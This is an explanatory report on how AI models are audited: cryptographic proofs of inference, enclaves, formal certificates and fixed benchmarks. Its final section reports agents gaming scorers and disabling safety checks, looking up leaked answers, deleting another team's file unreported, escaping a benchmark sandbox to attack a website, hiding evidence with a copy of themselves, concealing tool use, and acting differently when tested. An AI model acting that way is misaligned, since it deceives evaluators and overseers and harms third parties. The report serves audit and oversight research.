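Checking takes much less work than repeating the calculation. Many proof systems turn the calculation into polynomials that agree everywhere if, and only if, the developer did it correctly, so the auditor can compare them at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the auditor picks from 2^124 possible points, a wrong calculation passes with a probability of less than 1 in 10^25.

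Unlike an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof can't keep the questions secret from the developer, who needs them to do the calculation. The developer should therefore commit to the weights before receiving the questions. It then can't train that model for the test, although it could train its next model on the same questions.

South, Camuto and colleagues proposed this kind of audit in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (2024). A zk-SNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. In the same year, Yadav and colleagues built FairProof, which lets a lender prove to a customer that its model would give the same decision to similar people who differ in, say, sex. FairProof proves a claim about every input in a set rather than a test score, but it handled only small networks. *FairZK* (2025) handled a model with 47 million weights by measuring fairness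 from the weights and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a dataset. Its proof took 343 seconds.

Language models are far larger. The best-known early system for proving their outputs was zkLLM (2024). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports its own timing of zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights, and *DiFR* (2025) gives zkLLM's times for a model with 13 billion. At the speed given for the larger model, proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days, plus the time for the commitments.

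Two much faster systems, FlashProve and Sable, appeared in November 2026. Anthropic introduced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve runs at about 110 tokens a second on one GPU, or nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes tests of that system on models with about 30 billion weights.

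| System | Weights in the model | Measured proving time | Hides the weights? | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass, plus 986 for the commitment | Yes | *DiFR* |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
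| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens, plus 39 minutes once for the commitment | Yes | Pogorelec |

At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove the answers to a 500-question multiple-choice test in under 80 minutes, allowing 1,024 tokens per question. Its default setting suits such a test because each proof covers only the model's most likely next token. However, it proves individual answers rather than a total score, so the auditor would see all 500 answers. Checking each proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, so checking the whole test would take a little over two hours.

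Sable's proofs cover entire replies, including the random choices a model makes when it writes. About 20,000 of these proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends them only for models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove the outputs of a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary chips round numbers in ways that vary from run to run, but a proof needs exact arithmetic, so the model must be converted to whole numbers. Solberg found that the converted version of one model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Benchmark scores seem to change less. On two other models, Sable's conversion stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics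 problems. These differences hardly matter if a model clears a pass mark easily, but they could matter when checking for rare failures, because nobody has shown that the two versions fail on the same inputs.

Software errors are another possible weakness. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

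Other researchers save time by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and reports one run on a model with 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* opens the calculation along selected paths through the network. Its proofs take milliseconds to produce but include some of the model's weights, which a company with a secret model may not want to release.

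### Substitution behind an API

A correctly proved score doesn't help customers who are served a different model. Song lists ways a provider could save money behind an API: switching to a smaller model when demand is high, compressing the weights further, skipping layers, ignoring earlier parts of a long conversation, cutting the reasoning budget, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. If a provider does any of this only occasionally, customers can't detect it from the text.

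*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) observes that red-teaming can expose safety problems in a deployed model but can't verify that it is the expected model. A cheaper model might pass the same tests, and even an honest provider's model gives varying answers, so a different answer doesn't prove that the model was replaced.

An auditor who has the weights can use a better method, described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). It makes a compact fingerprint from the model's internal values as the model answers. The auditor reruns the prompt on her own copy and checks whether the fingerprints match, allowing for rounding. Song objects that customers of a company with secret weights can't do this. An outside auditor usually can't either, unless the company gives her a copy of the weights.

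Attestation can show that the model being served is the one that was audited, without the developer handing over the weights. In the last part of the procedure by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer also serves the model from an enclave. The enclave looks up the published audit result, hashes the model that the developer loads, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the reply. A customer who gets a harmful answer could show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

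Zero-knowledge proofs can also link the audited model to the one in service. The developer uses one commitment for both the audit and the service, and proves that its replies come from the committed weights. If it updates the model during an audit, it has to publish a new commitment, and the auditor will notice that her score belongs to an older version. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

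A FlashProve proof takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as the reply itself, but an auditor needs proofs for only a sample of replies. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 1% of its replies. The provider first has to record all its replies, and the auditor then picks 300 at random and asks for proofs. By the sampling formula, she has about a 95% chance of picking at least one substituted reply. Proving one reply in a thousand would add 7% to 9% to the provider's GPU time.

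The provider would also have to serve the whole-number version of its model, or some honest replies would fail the check. FlashProve can optionally accept a looser match, and Song's design checks randomly chosen pieces of the model's normal calculation, with an allowance for rounding. Any allowance could let some cheating pass. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply without being caught. Stricter settings are available but require more computation.

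A commitment must also cover more than the weights, because the same weights can behave differently with different hidden prompts or a smaller reasoning budget. Song therefore includes the hidden prompts in the commitment.

### How much the answers reveal

Both methods can limit how much information leaves the developer. If every answer is yes or no, k answers can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities, so they release at most k bits. This limit holds whatever program runs inside the enclave, and even if the auditor chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.

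One pass-or-fail answer a week releases at most 52 bits a year. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so stealing it through these answers would take an auditor about 300 billion years. A score between 0 and 500 has 501 possible values and carries about nine bits, while separate pass-or-fail marks for 500 questions carry 500 bits. Full transcripts of 500 replies, each 1,000 tokens long, could carry about 8.5 million bits if the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. That is still less than a millionth of the bits in the weights, so the risk of model theft is a poor reason for withholding transcripts.

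The bound protects short secrets much less. At one bit a week, an auditor whose program could read a 256-bit encryption key could extract the whole key in about five years. She could learn the model's number of layers in seven weeks if it has no more than 128. A single bit can be sensitive if it reveals whether a state has broken a limit on training, or whether its model can help design a weapon.

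The calculation also assumes that only the agreed answers get out. If a result can arrive at any of 1,000 distinguishable times, its timing could carry another ten bits. Song points out that a failure to produce a proof can also reveal something about the model's hidden calculations, and requires that the size and timing of proofs not depend on secrets. If those channels are closed, the same limit would apply to a language model that explored freely inside an enclave and reported only a verdict.

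### Proof that a safeguard ran

Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs can stop a developer from inventing a score. If they cover the model in use, they can also reveal that it differs from the model tested. They provide no evidence that the test was good. A model that deliberately underperforms in an ordinary test can do the same inside a secure enclave, and the chip will still sign the misleading score.

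The same gap appears when developers attest to a safeguard instead of a test. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider a developer who runs an AI agent as an online service and claims to use a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages and actions. They put the agent and a public guardrail in an enclave, which attests to each reply. In their tests, users detected all 210 simulated attempts to alter the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply. The enclave made responses and guardrail checks about a third slower, and the machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one.

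The agent and guardrail reached their language models through APIs outside the enclave, so users still had to trust those services to run the right models. The guardrail also made mistakes. One version used the model Llama Guard 3 to classify messages as safe or unsafe and caught only 54% of the unsafe ones. Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could present a valid proof and still deceive users about safety, and that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

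## Formal certificates that hold for every input

A formal certificate is a mathematical proof that a system has a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a model answered 400 of 500 questions correctly, but it gives no information about question 501. A random test will usually miss a very rare failure, but no valid proof of the property exists if any input in the set violates it.

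A certificate has three parts: a mathematical description of the system, a specification that states the property, and a proof that the system as described meets the specification. Suppose a lender doubles an applicant's income, adds her savings (both in thousands of dollars), and approves any total of at least 100. The specification might be that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. This holds for every possible applicant because extra income always raises the total, so it can't push anyone below 100.

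The certificate could still mislead. If the lender's software treats incomes above $1 million as typing errors and refuses them, the description is wrong, so the proof doesn't apply to the real system. If savings differ between two ethnic groups, the lender may also approve them at unequal rates without violating the specification.

### A worked example: randomised smoothing

Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn any classifier into one with a guarantee against such changes. The new classifier makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The original classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.

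Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

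Changing the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and some may cross into the region where the classifier gives another label. The proof is based on the most fragile classifier that gives 99% of the original copies the same label. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, so a change of size 1 cuts the share from 99% to 63%, and a change of 1.16 cuts it to 50%, where the other label can overtake it. Every other classifier with the same probabilities keeps at least as large a share. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

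Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the formula for clean results puts pA above 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37. A finite sample therefore supports a claim about infinitely many altered pictures, with a small chance that the claim is wrong.

The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it holds even if someone has planted one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. A trigger that changes the input by less than R can't change the smoothed classifier's prediction, although smoothing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

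Changes larger than the radius of 1.16 fall outside the guarantee, including some that nobody would notice. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and brightening each by one step out of 255 is a change of size 1.52. A white sticker of three by three pixels on a black background is a change of about 5.2, so a backdoor triggered by such a sticker could survive. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have extended smoothing to cover sets of changes with other shapes, but someone still has to choose the shape.

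A wrong label can have as large a radius as a correct one, so Cohen and colleagues report the share of pictures whose label is both correct and certified. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 reached 49%, compared with 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Their best classifier for a radius of 3 reached 12%, compared with 44% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

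### How verifiers bound a network's outputs

Neural-network verifiers usually work from the model's weights instead of a sample of its outputs. A verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a set that must contain every value the network could produce from those ranges. If the final set contains no forbidden output, no input within the ranges can produce one. This is true even if the model can recognise a test, because the calculation isn't limited to test inputs.

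In a simple example, a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same with −x. The network adds the two outputs. The total never exceeds 1, because for any input at least one of the neurons outputs 0. But a verifier that records only a range for each neuron gets 0 to 1 for both, and so 0 to 2 for the total. It can't prove that the total stays below 1.5.

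Verifiers can get around this in two ways. They can split the problem, treating x from −1 to 0 separately from x from 0 to 1. In each half, one neuron always outputs 0, so the total is at most 1. Or they can use zonotopes, shapes that record how values vary together. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that a zonotope passes through linear steps exactly, while each nonlinear step is replaced by a straight line plus an allowance for error. Here the first neuron becomes 0.5x + 0.25 and the second −0.5x + 0.25, each give or take 0.25. When the verifier adds them, the x terms cancel, leaving 0.5 give or take 0.5, so the total is between 0 and 1.

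The allowances add up across the layers of a deep network, so a verifier may fail to prove a true property. Splitting the problem further helps, but the number of pieces can double with each neuron split. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report what the best tools can do. The main track set 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, which left about 6% unsolved. The problems included these:

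| Network | Number of weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys set rules across ranges of five flight measurements |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The label stays the same throughout a box around a sentence and its paraphrases |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
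| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to selected pixels, from a single one up to the whole picture |

The largest of these is about 2,900 times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-weight language model used to test FlashProve. The vision transformers belong to the same design family as language models, but have only two or three layers and label about 60% of pictures correctly.

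The sentence classifier comes closest to an audit question about chatbots. One version recognises when a user asks whether she is talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box around the numbers for known paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model itself, or new paraphrases whose numbers fall outside the box.

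Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the worst tool gave 955, partly because of a late bug. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

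Research on formal certificates for language models has so far covered only narrow sets of inputs or outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies CORA, another competition entrant, to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about a model's inner workings on a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around that input. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) adapts model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible states, to generated text. Such a search needs tight bounds because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. With ten candidates for each token, there are 100 million possible replies of eight tokens and 10^80 possible replies of eighty tokens.

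### Proofs about the software around a model

Ordinary software is easier to certify than a neural network because programmers can usually state what each part should do. The obstacle used to be the labour of proving that the code does it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Experts needed years to produce a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

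AI now does much of this work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of computer-checked proof in 11 days. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it matters little if a language model invents a false step, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries. The project began with fuzz tests, programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee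 holds "for inputs under 64 MB within a modeled RISC-V and Linux environment" (RISC-V is a chip design). The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzz test could try more than a tiny fraction of them. But the proofs don't cover larger inputs, a different chip, or any part of a library that the test program never uses.

Smith (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Nobody will read all of them. If the checker is sound, people don't need to read the proofs, but they do have to read the specification and the description of the machine. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the main code library behind the messaging service Signal. Their 6.5 million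 lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that readers must take on trust or check for themselves.

Both projects deal with compiled machine code, so a compiler fault can't undermine the result. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of the same kind that covers a whole Linux program from start to finish on the x86 chips used in most servers and many PCs.

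### When the description or specification is wrong

A proof checker doesn't test whether a formal description of a program matches the program's real code. Tolmach and Klaus recount a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database, in a formal language. Claude's description was close to the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

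The specification can also be wrong. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked an AI tool to translate the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the new claim covered no cases and could be proved. An AI system rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken statements this way instead of reporting a bug. In an audit, the developer has the same incentive, so the auditor needs to read the specification herself and check which cases its conditions exclude.

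### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes certificates for AI systems themselves. A "world model" would describe mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification would state which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would produce a proof that others can check. The argument is that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous, so they should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, the developer should have to demonstrate safety. Testing alone can't do this for very rare failures, because it would take too many trials.

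Critics can object that many harms are hard to specify formally. A proof that a model never helps anyone make a dangerous pathogen, for example, would need a mathematical definition of "help" and a world model good enough to predict what readers do with an answer. A paragraph on growing bacteria might help a student or a terrorist, and an auditor can't tell which from the text alone.

One reply is that many AI systems have narrower jobs. The rules for collision avoidance fit into a few inequalities, and VNN-COMP includes neural networks for managing power grids, with limits on voltage and on the load on each line. Another reply is that a specification can forbid more than the harm itself. A proof that a model's sandbox never opens a network connection, whatever the model outputs, rules out many kinds of attack without defining any of them. However, blocking network access makes the model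 less useful, and people may still act on its answers.

Supporters also expect AI to help write the specifications and world models. The results on Etcd suggest that people would have to check this work closely. They can check a description of a program by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results, but they can't do this for a city or an economy, where experiments may be slow, dangerous or impossible. A bound on the probability of harm has the same problem, because it depends on the probabilities in the world model. The objection is therefore much stronger against certifying a general-purpose assistant than against certifying a flight controller or a sandbox.

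### Can a certificate find a failure nobody has named?

A certificate can rule out a failure that nobody named if the stated property excludes it. A proof that a program has no memory errors rules out every bug that would cause one, including kinds that no programmer has imagined. But even broad properties like this leave large gaps. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. For example, a program may show one customer another's files without ever crashing. Similarly, a proof that small changes in wording never alter GPT-4o's answers would not have revealed its sycophancy, because the model could have flattered users equally whatever the wording.

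Trying to write a proof can also expose bugs. In Anthropic's project, Claude found bugs in the libraries that had gone undetected for years, and had to patch some of them to complete the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a model to formalise a related piece of software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They explain that formalising makes people and models spell out their assumptions, some of which turn out to be false.

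Finding bugs through failed proofs is exploratory, because someone has to work out why a proof failed to know what to look at next. An auditor who receives only the finished certificate learns that the patched version doesn't crash, but not what was wrong with the old version, which customers may still be running.

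## What happens when models face fixed benchmarks

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will write, so fixed-question audits of these models mostly use benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks that every model attempts under the same conditions, with the scoring rule agreed in advance. Benchmarks work well for visible failures. Testers can compare models, repeat runs to see how much the score varies by chance, and test each new release the same way as the last.

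In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, launched a public collection of such results called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. As Faisal explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent has cheated if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the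 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. The benchmark also shows a trend, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Small differences are less conclusive. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, almost reaching GPT-6.2 Sol's score at one end and Gemini 4 Neon's at the other.

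An average can also hide where a model cheats. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The difference would matter to a customer whose work resembles that one scenario. Gray Swan publishes separate results for each environment, which helps distinguish these cases.

The rate also depends on how the task is worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026), Hoang told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured "your ability" to play chess. A strong chess program was available on the same machine, and the model used it in all 20 games without admitting it afterwards. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model did not use the program in any of five games. With so few games, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 45%, but that is still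 far below 20 out of 20. Some of what a benchmark counts as cheating may therefore be a defensible reading of a vague rule, though the model's failure to admit using the program is harder to excuse.

### Leaked answers and selected results

A score can be too high because the answers have leaked. A developer may have trained the model on them, perhaps by accident when it collected web pages, or an agent with internet access may look them up during the test. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used an AI tool to search its old test logs for such lookups, and staff checked each successful case. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the model must find a secret string, GPT-5 succeeded three times and its predecessor o3 once by finding published solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair old bugs in real software, o3 twice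 looked up a later version of the code and read how someone else had fixed the bug.

A later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found many more cases. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so about 78 of 210 passes involved cheating. The models searched for published solutions, read flag files in the testing system, and probed the software container they were running in. Cheating made some models' scores up to five times too high. Kouremetis puts the cheating rate that CAISI found on Cybench at 0.3% of logs. The two studies used different models and counted differently, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from newer models and how much from closer reading.

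Developers can also improve a score by choosing which results to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site calculates ratings from the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

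If a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and chance moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 31 points too high on average. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by around 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its comparisons. The researchers then entered several variants on the real site and found that this gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

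A developer can game an audit with a pass mark in the same way, by testing several models and reporting only one that passes. If each unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer that tests ten has a 65% chance of at least one pass. Fixing the questions in advance doesn't prevent this, so the agreement would also have to require the developer to report every attempt.

### Models that recognise the test

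Even a secret benchmark with fully reported results can mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

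This suggests that Fable 5.2 cheats less when it believes it is being tested. It doesn't show how often the model recognises a test unaided, because the prompt announced the test. The 34% may be too low, since the model could have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line. The comparison covers only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

Results on other tasks also raise doubts about Fable 5.2's low scores. On a wider set of honeypots still under development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gives them the same score. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer, and according to peralice, it seems to exploit weak scorers about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, a benchmark made of honeypots would make Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is in ordinary work.

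Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal states as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method, which comes from the system card, the safety document published with Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's belief that it is being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

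A black-box auditor would miss many of these cases, because a model can treat a situation as a test without saying so in its output. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, the 43% can't be used to correct a score.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better, as Fable 5.2 did, but a model that thinks nothing is real might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations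 that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Models that game the scorer

Most benchmarks use a program to score the answers, and a model can satisfy the program without doing the task. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o had to exploit a particular software flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending the server random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server was down, so GPT-4o passed. In a SWE-bench task, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a safety check fail, but it switched the check off instead.

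Gaming a benchmark can involve actions well outside the task. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the sealed environment of a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the benchmark's scorer.

Cheating can leave an evaluator unable to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon". A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its time horizon estimate depended on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

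| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found an easier way, while counting it as success credits the model with software it never wrote. Excluding the runs left no data for several of the longest tasks, because the model had cheated on the tasks that mattered most. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model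 was not far beyond its rivals.

The transcripts contained information that the score did not. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that would reveal the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. METR learned from OpenAI of incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

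METR found some of this reassuring. The misbehaviour was so open that METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is consistent with an honest agent, but also with one that cheats in ways the scorer misses. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle the question, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

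METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Secret items, tighter tests and realistic settings

Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but this doesn't fix a weak scoring method. CAISI used a partly private version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark with the overloaded server, and several models still exploited flaws in its scoring. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks in which they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. It scored the results partly with extra tests that the agents couldn't see, but these added very little to what an AI judge had already detected.

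New items can replace leaked ones, but they don't stop an agent from looking up answers. CAISI points out that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. New items also make scores harder to compare over time, unless testers run the older models on them too. Gray Swan uses a fixed benchmark to test safeguards, and gets new attacks for it from public competitions in which people are free to explore. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave, and 157,308 of the attempts succeeded.

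Testers can also close the loopholes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that scores the work. Simple changes to the environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. But testers can close only the loopholes they know about. Thaman also found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on harder versions, so a benchmark that is too easy will make a model look more honest than it is.

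Telling models not to cheat works less well. In the study by Kouremetis, increasingly stern warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. The warnings made four models cheat more. Others moved from searching the web to probing the test system, where cheating may be harder to spot. A score obtained with a warning is also weak evidence of what the model would do for a customer who doesn't give one.

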